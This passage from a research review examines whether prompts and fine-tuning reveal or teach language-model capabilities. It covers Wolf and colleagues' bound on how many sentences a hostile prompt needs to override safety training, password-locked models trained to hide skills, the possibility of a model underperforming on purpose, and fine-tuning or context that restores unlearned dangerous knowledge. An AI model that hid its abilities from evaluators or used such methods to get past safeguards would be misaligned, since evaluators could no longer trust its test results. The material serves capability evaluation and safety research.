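Now suppose the target is a coin that is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Both biases are within the range of the training data, and a long prompt could select either. But no prompt makes this predictor treat the coin as "either 0.2 or 0.8", because the curve θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ never has more than one peak. The table compares this predictor's forecasts with those of a predictor trained only on 0.2 and 0.8 coins, in equal numbers.

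| Flips so far | All biases: forecast | After one more head | Only 0.2 and 0.8: forecast | After one more head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| 3 tails | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.209 | 0.235 |
| 19 heads in 98 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.680 |

After 50 heads in 100 flips, both predictors forecast 0.5. The predictor trained on all biases now assigns nearly all its probability to the coin being fair or close to it, so another head barely changes its forecast. The other predictor still assigns equal probability to its two coins, so one more head makes it strongly favor the 0.8 coin.

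The same coins illustrate the novelty limit. Suppose the 100 flips alternated strictly between heads and tails. Most people would notice the pattern and expect it to continue. The forecast of the predictor trained on all biases stays near 0.5 however long the alternation lasts, because it depends on the number of heads and not on their order. The predictor was trained only on independent flips, so it assigns no probability to an alternating rule.

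Genewein and colleagues tested part of this on real networks, which they trained on coins of all biases. They tried every possible prompt of six flips for the 0.2 coin, and none was optimal. The formula implies this, since it gives a forecast of 0.125 after six flips with no heads and 0.25 with one. They then tried soft prompts, which are sequences of numerical vectors tuned by training while the network's weights stay fixed. A soft prompt of length six was optimal for the 0.2 coin. For the mixture of two coins, no prompt of either kind was optimal at that length, and a soft prompt of length 25 did no better, but fine-tuning all the weights reached the optimum.

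Another result from Genewein and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that prompts select among learned behaviours. They applied soft prompts to a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, that still had its random initial weights. With a suitable soft prompt, the network predicted flips from coins of all biases almost as well as the ideal predictor, though its predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to tune the prompt. Because the network was untrained, it had no learned behaviours to select. Either the tuning, which used 256,000 sequences of flips, put the necessary information into the soft prompt, or a random network can already carry out useful computations. Genewein and colleagues favour something like the second explanation.

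This result is weak evidence about text prompts, because an ordinary user can't type a soft prompt and the technique had very little effect on an untrained network of an older type. But it does reveal a gap in the argument, because even if a capability depends on something already in the weights, training didn't necessarily put it there.

### How closely language models follow the theory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave the coin problem to open language models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. When told in words how often the coin landed on heads, the models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80%. The models with instruction training did somewhat better.

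Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips noticeably improved the forecasts, but even a hundred did not make them exact. To study how the forecasts changed, Gupta and colleagues switched the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. The ideal predictor for a coin that never changes would finish near 0.5, because it counts every flip equally. The models' forecasts better fitted a modified rule that gradually gives less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian behaviour but do not claim that the models are Bayesian.

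If older flips count for less, the order of the flips affects the prediction, which it should not when the flips are independent. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats such order effects as proof that present language models are not exact Bayesian predictors, but accepts that their predictions can be close to Bayesian. In Xie and colleagues' small networks, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

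Another test is whether a model's forecasts drift when it continues a sequence with its own outputs. Those outputs contain no new evidence about the world, so on average they shouldn't change a Bayesian predictor's forecasts. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise the forecasts, reports that *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found violations of this property. The 2024 paper concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

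Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, describe the Bayesian model as exact for idealised predictors and as a good approximation in artificial settings such as fitting straight lines. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

These findings weaken the strongest argument for the substantive reading. Under Bayes' rule, a task with no probability in training can never gain any from a prompt, but a model that only roughly follows the rule might not have this limit. The findings don't refute the reading itself, since a model could select among learned behaviours by some process that isn't Bayesian. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be hard to decide what counts as a substantially new task for the largest models, because nobody can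 write down the mixture of tasks in their training data.

### Behaviour that training has made rare

Dangerous behaviour is often not new to a model. Pretraining text contains plenty of abuse and deception, and safety training then makes the model less likely to produce them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether making a behaviour rare is enough to protect against hostile prompts. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

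P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight on the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. This is the Bayesian account with only two tasks. After a prompt, the odds that the bad component governs the next sentence are

odds = α/(1 − α) × e^L, where L = ln[P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)]

L is the total log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the prompt is under the bad component than under the good one. Each sentence of the prompt adds to or subtracts from L.

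Suppose every sentence adds one unit, and α is one in a million. After 14 sentences, e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the odds are slightly better than even. After 20 sentences, they are about 485 to 1. If α is one in a trillion, reaching even odds takes about 28 sentences, so making the bad component a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed. But if α is zero, the odds stay at zero whatever the prompt.

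Wolf and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative level γ. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where β is the least evidence that a further sentence adds on average. With α at one in a million, β at one and ε at 0.01, this comes to about 20 sentences. Common defences lengthen the prompt without ruling it out. If the developer generates n answers and releases only the best, the bound grows by ln(n)/β, which is fewer than five extra sentences for a hundred answers. A fixed safety instruction in front of the conversation adds a length roughly proportional to its own.

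The theorem depends on strong assumptions about the components. One can always write a model as a mixture by grouping its training sources into better and worse ones. But the theorem also requires that the bad component behave badly after every possible prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable at every length, so that further sentences keep adding evidence.

A model can give harmful output a small probability without meeting either condition. The final step of a language model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful text has some probability. Harding and Sharadin's random program UNIFORM also gives every harmful text some probability, but no prompt can make it more likely to produce one. The theorem applies only if the harmful behaviour forms a coherent pattern that the model can pick up from its context.

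Whether real models meet these conditions is uncertain. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so when Wolf and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models, they used models fine-tuned to show a bad behaviour as stand-ins for P₋. They estimated β at 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 10 trillion and one in 66 million. At those values, reaching even odds would take between one and six sentences. In the test they describe most fully, the 13-billion-weight chat model began to behave like the stand-in after about three sentences, and a default safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

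These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't establish that the chat model is such a mixture. The tests also used attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express without any rare skill. If a prompt shifts a model entirely to its bad component, the model can do whatever that component can do, which may or may not include writing a working cyberattack. The mixture theory explains how a prompt could stop a model from refusing a dangerous request, but it gives no reason to think the model has the skill to carry it out.

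Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times smaller for a model that had not had safety training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer (a lower α) but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour (a higher β), so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect. With invented figures, a model with α at one in a hundred and β at one would need 4.6 sentences to reach even odds. If safety training cut α to one in a trillion but raised β to five, the model would need 5.5 sentences.

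### What a prompt cannot change in attention

The Bayesian theories treat the network as a black box. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) instead examines attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's context. For each position i, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the positions j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ depend on what is at those positions and on matrices fixed by training.

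Consider what happens in the first layer when someone puts a one-token prompt in front of a text. The prompt receives some share aᵢ of the attention, and the attention to the rest of the text becomes

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ(1 − aᵢ)

If a word gave 60% of its attention to one word, 30% to another and 10% to a third, and the prompt now receives half, the figures become 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still receives twice as much attention as the second. The layer's output at position i changes from tᵢ to

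t′ᵢ = aᵢb + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ

where b is a vector that depends on the prompt but not on the text after it. The prompt pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the text affects only how hard it pushes. A longer prompt offers several such directions but still leaves the relative attention within the text unchanged. Fine-tuning can alter the matrices themselves, and with them which words receive the most attention.

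Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences with prefix-tuning, which optimises numerical vectors at the start of every layer while the weights stay fixed. Any ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, though the reverse is not true. So if no prefix can get the model to do a task, no prompt placed before the input can either.

Researchers trained a single-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, and prefix-tuning gave 0%. The trained network attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

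A second network had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. With the right prefix, its accuracy on the chosen task rose to between 90 and 98%. Here the prefix picked out one of the behaviours the network had learned in training, which is how prompts work on the substantive reading.

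Petrov and colleagues then trained a deeper network on the same four tasks and tested it on two it had never seen. The first was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each. The network scored 0% without a prefix and 93% with one. The second was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred in the list, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 became 1, 2, 2, 1. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on this. To check whether the prefix had too few adjustable values, they compared it on a four-layer network with a small correction to the weights that had the same number. The prefix still failed, scoring 0%, while the correction scored 92%.

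The sorting-and-adding result complicates the step from dispositions to development. The network had been trained on both operations but never on their combination, which it could not perform until it was given the prefix. Petrov and colleagues count this as combining existing skills. To cover such cases, the elicitation claim must allow that prompts can combine learned behaviours as well as select them, and a combination can be dangerous even when its parts are not.

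The limits Petrov and colleagues found are also narrower than they may appear. The rule about relative attention holds exactly only within one layer. The prompt changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can alter attention in later layers, though in more restricted ways than fine-tuning can. The analysis covers prompts placed before the text and may not apply to those placed after it. Petrov and colleagues studied tiny networks and leave open how far the results apply to large language models. They later showed that a prefix can make a transformer with certain specially chosen weights approximate any function from one sequence to another.

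They nevertheless conclude that if prompts can't teach a model new skills, then hostile prompts that produce harmful behaviour must be using skills the model already had, and safety training must have masked those skills without removing them. This applies the elicitation claim to jailbreaks, and it is plausible for prompts that contain no technical help. But it assumes that the prompt did not supply the skill, so a successful jailbreak can't also be evidence for that assumption.

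## How researchers tell a dormant capability from an absent one

If a model reliably succeeds at a task with some prompt, it has the capability, provided the prompt doesn't do the task for it. Failure is harder to interpret, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has found, and finding it can be computationally hard.

Testing even one prompt takes many attempts, because a model picks tokens partly at random. If it fails the same problem 128 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 3/128, or about 2.3%, by a standard statistical rule. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats anything below that level as inability, though a model with a 2.3% success rate would produce about 23 correct answers in a thousand attempts.

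*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. This condition excludes the prompts that caused problems for Harding and Sharadin's analysis, but it doesn't settle how much help a prompt can give before it counts as supplying the capability. The paper calls a capability "hidden" from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out, so a user may already have found a capability that the developer doesn't know about.

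### Models with a skill that researchers hid

To find out how well a test detects hidden capabilities, researchers need models whose capabilities they already know. Few natural examples exist. In one, from 2022, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid skills in models deliberately, as Hofstätter and colleagues later did for *The Elicitation Game*. They trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training prompts without it contained some other irrelevant sentence, so that the model would respond only to the right one.

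The researchers then tried to recover the skills without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on good answers from GPT-4 or a reference set.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Good examples needed to recover most of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek 7B, code version | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek 7B, maths version | Pythia 1B | Often one |
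| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek 7B, code version | Pythia 1B | A few, but recovery was incomplete |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

The multiple-choice task may have needed so many more examples than the tasks with long answers because each of its answers is a single letter. The task also shows that fine-tuning can reveal a skill that prompting does not. The prompts already included a question with its correct answer, but the locked model had learned to do badly anyway.

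The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, did better than Llama but often far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on the outputs of an earlier Claude.

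Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no examples of good answers. In each of 50 rounds, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems and trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining bugs. It worked much less well for maths, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced few correct answers to reward. Models that imitated random text made no progress.

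Naturally dormant skills may be harder to recover than these. The locked models had been trained on the same tasks they were tested on, so good answers were readily available, and a simple password rule determined whether the models gave good or bad ones. A real model may fail to show a skill for more complicated reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model, and they consider their results less informative about such cases.

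They tested part of this worry on small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some networks learned all the functions and then learned to hide half of them. Others had the password rule in their training data from the start, and unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small. A skill that a model has never openly shown may therefore be harder to bring out than one that later training covered up.

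### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

When an ordinary model shows a skill after fine-tuning, researchers don't know whether it had the skill beforehand. One clue is the number of training examples. Harding and Sharadin argued that a skill that appears after very little training was probably there already. But the number alone can mislead, because one long example may contain a complete method.

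It also matters whether the examples contain what the model needed to learn. Reynolds and McDonell's argument about French applies to fine-tuning too, because a model that translates well after training on a few dozen sentence pairs must have learned the language earlier. But one example could convey the whole of an invented rule, such as swapping the first and last letters of every word. If the model then applied the rule correctly, researchers couldn't tell from that success whether it had learned the rule from the example.

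The locked models provide cleaner evidence of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model's coding and maths skills, and found that training on examples from one subject helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Correct programs don't teach competition maths, so the maths skill must already have been in the weights. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers also raised the score slightly, although those answers didn't demonstrate the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues consider this effect an artefact of their locking method and too small to explain the main results.

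Fine-tuning can give good evidence that the weights already contained a skill, but it doesn't show that any prompt would have brought the skill out. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability covers what someone could exploit by prompting alone. People who have the weights, or whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model, can exploit more.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

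Researchers have had the same argument about the training that produces "reasoning" models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This training includes no worked solutions. If the model can then solve new problems, either the training gave it a new ability or it could already solve them occasionally.

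Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the model's chance of solving problem A from 10% to 90% but lowers its chance of solving problem B from 2% to zero.

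| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the original model could solve more of the test if given repeated attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts. On two competition problems, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training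 made existing reasoning more reliable and added nothing fundamentally new.

With enough attempts, a model could reach right answers by luck, as Harding and Sharadin's random program would. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

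They found a different pattern with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. This fits the point about where the information comes from, since the stronger model's solutions can contain methods the student lacked, while marking the student's own answers right or wrong can't supply them.

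Several papers from 2026 dispute the conclusion about reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the total number of problems a model can solve may hide real gains. They followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The model kept losing problems after it had mostly stopped gaining new ones. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average success on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

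Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. On the harder tests, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. With no correct attempts to reward, the training could only make the sampled mistakes less probable. It showed the model no correct solutions, so those the model later found must have come from what was already in its weights, even if it had been practically unable to reach them. A refined version of the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3% on one competition test, but changed it by less than half a percentage point on three others. All of these experiments used models with about seven billion weights and a single set of training problems.

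*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how practice on easy steps could make hard problems solvable. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising each step to 70% increases that to about 17% (0.7⁵). The researchers trained models only on single steps in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of 60%.

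*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts this as a new capability, but that conclusion depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,000. For the same change in the model, a researcher who stops at 128 attempts will probably conclude that training created a capability, while one who continues to 2,000 will almost certainly conclude that it made an existing capability reliable.

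Training might be more likely to teach new capabilities on tasks with tools, because a model can use the results of one search to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which required it to find the director first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never had, and failed one that the base model had solved. On maths problems, which the training did not include, it gained three and lost three.

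Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion, but the evidence is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about a fifth of the time. The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that a model trained to imitate expert searches on the same problems missed, and missed one that the imitating model solved. Their analysis also suggests that the gains drew on existing abilities. Reinforcement learning shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and most of the improvement was in how it used the results.

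In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Without the teacher's solutions, it fell by half a point. The two clues from fine-tuning conflict here. The new material came from outside the model, which suggests teaching, but the small number of solutions, about sixty, suggests that they mostly helped the model use abilities it already had.

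Looking inside the network has not settled whether a missing capability is dormant or absent. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present by the end, and describes them as new abilities. But the patterns might have appeared earlier on problems that weren't tested, just as a capability might appear with a prompt that wasn't tried.

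The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. It cites a proof that methods of this kind can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Real models give every text some probability, so in practice the limit is how many attempts researchers can run.

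For a dangerous task, how many attempts are useful depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone who can run code and see whether it works could benefit from a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts, while someone who can't tell good instructions from bad ones needs a model that is usually right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a related point about problems that a model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts and a means of checking help most. Reinforcement learning that makes a rare success common can therefore greatly increase risk even if it creates no new capability.

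### What safety training and unlearning remove

Unlearning goes further than safety training and is meant to remove the knowledge itself, usually by training the model to do badly on questions about a dangerous subject. Bad answers after this training, like refusals, don't show whether the knowledge is gone.

Several of the 2023 and 2024 studies that Greenblatt and colleagues review support Harding and Sharadin's point that a little further training undoes safety training. Others found that jailbreaks could recover capabilities that developers had tried to remove, including by unlearning. These results suggest that many of the methods then in use hid capabilities without erasing them, which is roughly what Wolf and colleagues' model, in which a bad component becomes rare but survives, would predict. The studies provide little evidence about methods developed since.

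Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning restores a capability, it may be hard to know whether the training revealed it or taught it again. If training on an unrelated subject restores knowledge the model had supposedly forgotten, that knowledge was still there. If recovery requires training on the forgotten subject itself, the model may have learned it again. Unlearning has still achieved something if retraining the model requires someone to supply the missing knowledge, because that person must already have it or be able to get it.

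Ordinary training can also make a model lose some of its abilities, as with the problems that models stopped solving during reinforcement learning. One explanation is that the trained models vary their answers less, so they no longer produce their rarer solutions. Yue and colleagues tested this by making a trained model's choice of tokens more random until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model, so reduced variety was only part of the cause. They did not test whether a few examples would restore the lost solutions.

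### What an evaluator may infer from a failed test

A test result on its own is a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI treats its own test results this way. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what would justify one.

In Redwood Research's account, the developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security flaws a model could insert into a company's code each month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can from the model, and uses the result to estimate the worst harm the model could cause in use. The estimate holds only for a specific deployment, with its own users and tools.

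Developers hire testers to stand in for the people who might misuse a model. The testers' best result is an upper bound on what those people could get from the model only if the testers are at least as capable. Redwood gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists likely to try. They would not outperform everyone who could download a model with public weights. Prompting methods and scaffolding also improve, so an upper bound can go out of date. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests and respond to what it finds, but it can't recall weights it has already released.

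Fine-tuning gives an upper bound on what a model can do only if the training penalises poor performance and removes it. Training on examples written by people may not do this when the model's best approach is unlike a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, and a model trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage. Good examples are also expensive, so a developer may not have enough of them. A future model might be able to learn from its context over weeks, and it would be difficult to bring out that ability by training on short tasks.

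Training a model to test whether it already has a skill can also teach it that skill. The more closely the training tasks resemble the test, the more likely it is that success reflects new learning. But if they differ too much, the training may fail to bring out a skill the model has. A developer that wants an upper bound on the model's abilities can accept the risk of teaching the skill, since overestimating the model is the safer mistake, but a researcher who wants to know where a capability came from needs to rule out new learning.

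Experiments with locked models can show that a method recovers hidden skills up to a level the researchers already know about, but not whether a model has abilities above that level that nobody has seen. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and doesn't think companies need to resolve every complication now, as long as their simplifying assumptions are clear and well motivated.

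Most published tests fall far short of this standard, and many don't attempt an upper bound at all. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't say when their tests took place, so the researchers estimated the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

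Many papers also omit the test conditions a reader needs to interpret a failure. Among those on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. The combined effect of test conditions can be large. If nine features of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, each reduced measured performance by 10%, the test would capture only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what the system could do. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real effects are not independent in this way, and that one improvement can make up for the lack of another.

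A failed test supports a claim only about the model tested and the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of fine-tuning used. The case for absence is stronger when skilled testers have tried good examples and the model still fails, especially if the same methods have recovered similar skills in locked models. An old model's failure on a single plain prompt is almost no evidence that current systems lack a capability. It doesn't show that they have it either, and Gringras and Salahshoor stress that finding out would require rerunning the test on a current model.

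## What the context can add that the weights lack

Researchers can be more confident that a model's weights lack something when they control the training data or invent a task that no training data could contain. If the model then succeeds once the missing material is in its context, the context must have supplied part of the capability. That would contradict the substantive form of the elicitation claim, which is that a prompt can only select or combine what training put in the weights.

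### Knowledge that training left out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained language models from scratch. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier screened such documents during the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

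The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that experts had written as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

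O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity on harmful topics. It quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained little of the suppressed knowledge, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

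The resistance has limits. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that its 10,000 steps are not many. They expect an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text than computing power.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each one that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at this task too, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

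This is strong evidence that context can supply knowledge the weights lack, because the researchers had kept that knowledge out of training. But the task was much easier than planning an experiment, since the models only had to find an answer stated in the abstract. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe a case that depends more on what the model already knows. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big", "striped" and "cat" for other purposes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. They call this "ununlearning". They argue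 that it would happen even if the model had never read about tigers, so a developer who wants to stop a model from engaging with a subject also has to filter its inputs and outputs.

Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments. The context contributes different amounts in the two cases. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, the abstract contained the answer. The definition of a tiger is only a few words long, and it works because nearly everything it refers to is already in the weights. The tiger case is closer to that of the network that learned to sort and to add one, and needed a prefix to do both.

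### Recognising a task and learning one

Context might also teach a model how to do something. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate this from recognising a familiar task. They gave models examples from 16 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and changed the labels in three ways:

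- With correct labels, the model could both recognise the task and learn from the pairings.
- With random labels, the pairings were useless, but the model could still recognise from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" what kind of task it was.
- With abstract labels, a number or symbol stood for each answer. The meaning of each symbol changed from one test to the next, so the model could get it only from the examples.

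With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and more examples hardly improved on this. With abstract labels, small models did badly regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones.

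Pan and colleagues call the second ability task learning, but the models learned very little from the prompt. If a model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, it only has to learn which is 0 and which is 1. That is one bit of information, plus whatever indicates that the task is about sentiment. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores with abstract labels rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues also concede that the models might be matching the patterns to concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning would be an advanced kind of recognition.

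*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) makes the distinction more precise by identifying two separate circuits in small networks. One collects statistics from the context, such as how often one symbol follows another, and uses them directly. The other condenses the context into an internal summary of the task, which later layers use to process new input. This second circuit recognises tasks, but under stricter conditions it can also handle tasks that were not in training. Evidence that a model is recognising a task therefore doesn't prove that the task was in its training data.

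*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a direct exception to the Bayesian limit on prompting, under which a prompt can't give any probability to a task that had none in training. The researchers trained models on a fixed set of tasks, each using different numbers to turn inputs into outputs. A perfectly trained model would treat every prompt as coming from one of those tasks, so it should fail on a new one. But the models first learned the average of the training tasks, then came close to a general solution that also worked on new tasks, and only later memorised the training tasks.

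In the middle phase, the prompt gave the model numbers that were in none of its training tasks. The new tasks belonged to the same simple family as the old ones, so training had taught the model how to find the numbers. A supporter of the elicitation claim could count that general method as the capability, but would then have to accept that a prompt can specify a task that training never included.

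### Translating a language from one book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with so little published text that it was probably absent from language models' training data. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book into a language model's prompt and reported that the model could then translate between Kalamang and English. Unlike a few dozen sentence pairs, which can't teach anyone French, a 500-page book with more than 1,000 example sentences might teach some Kalamang.

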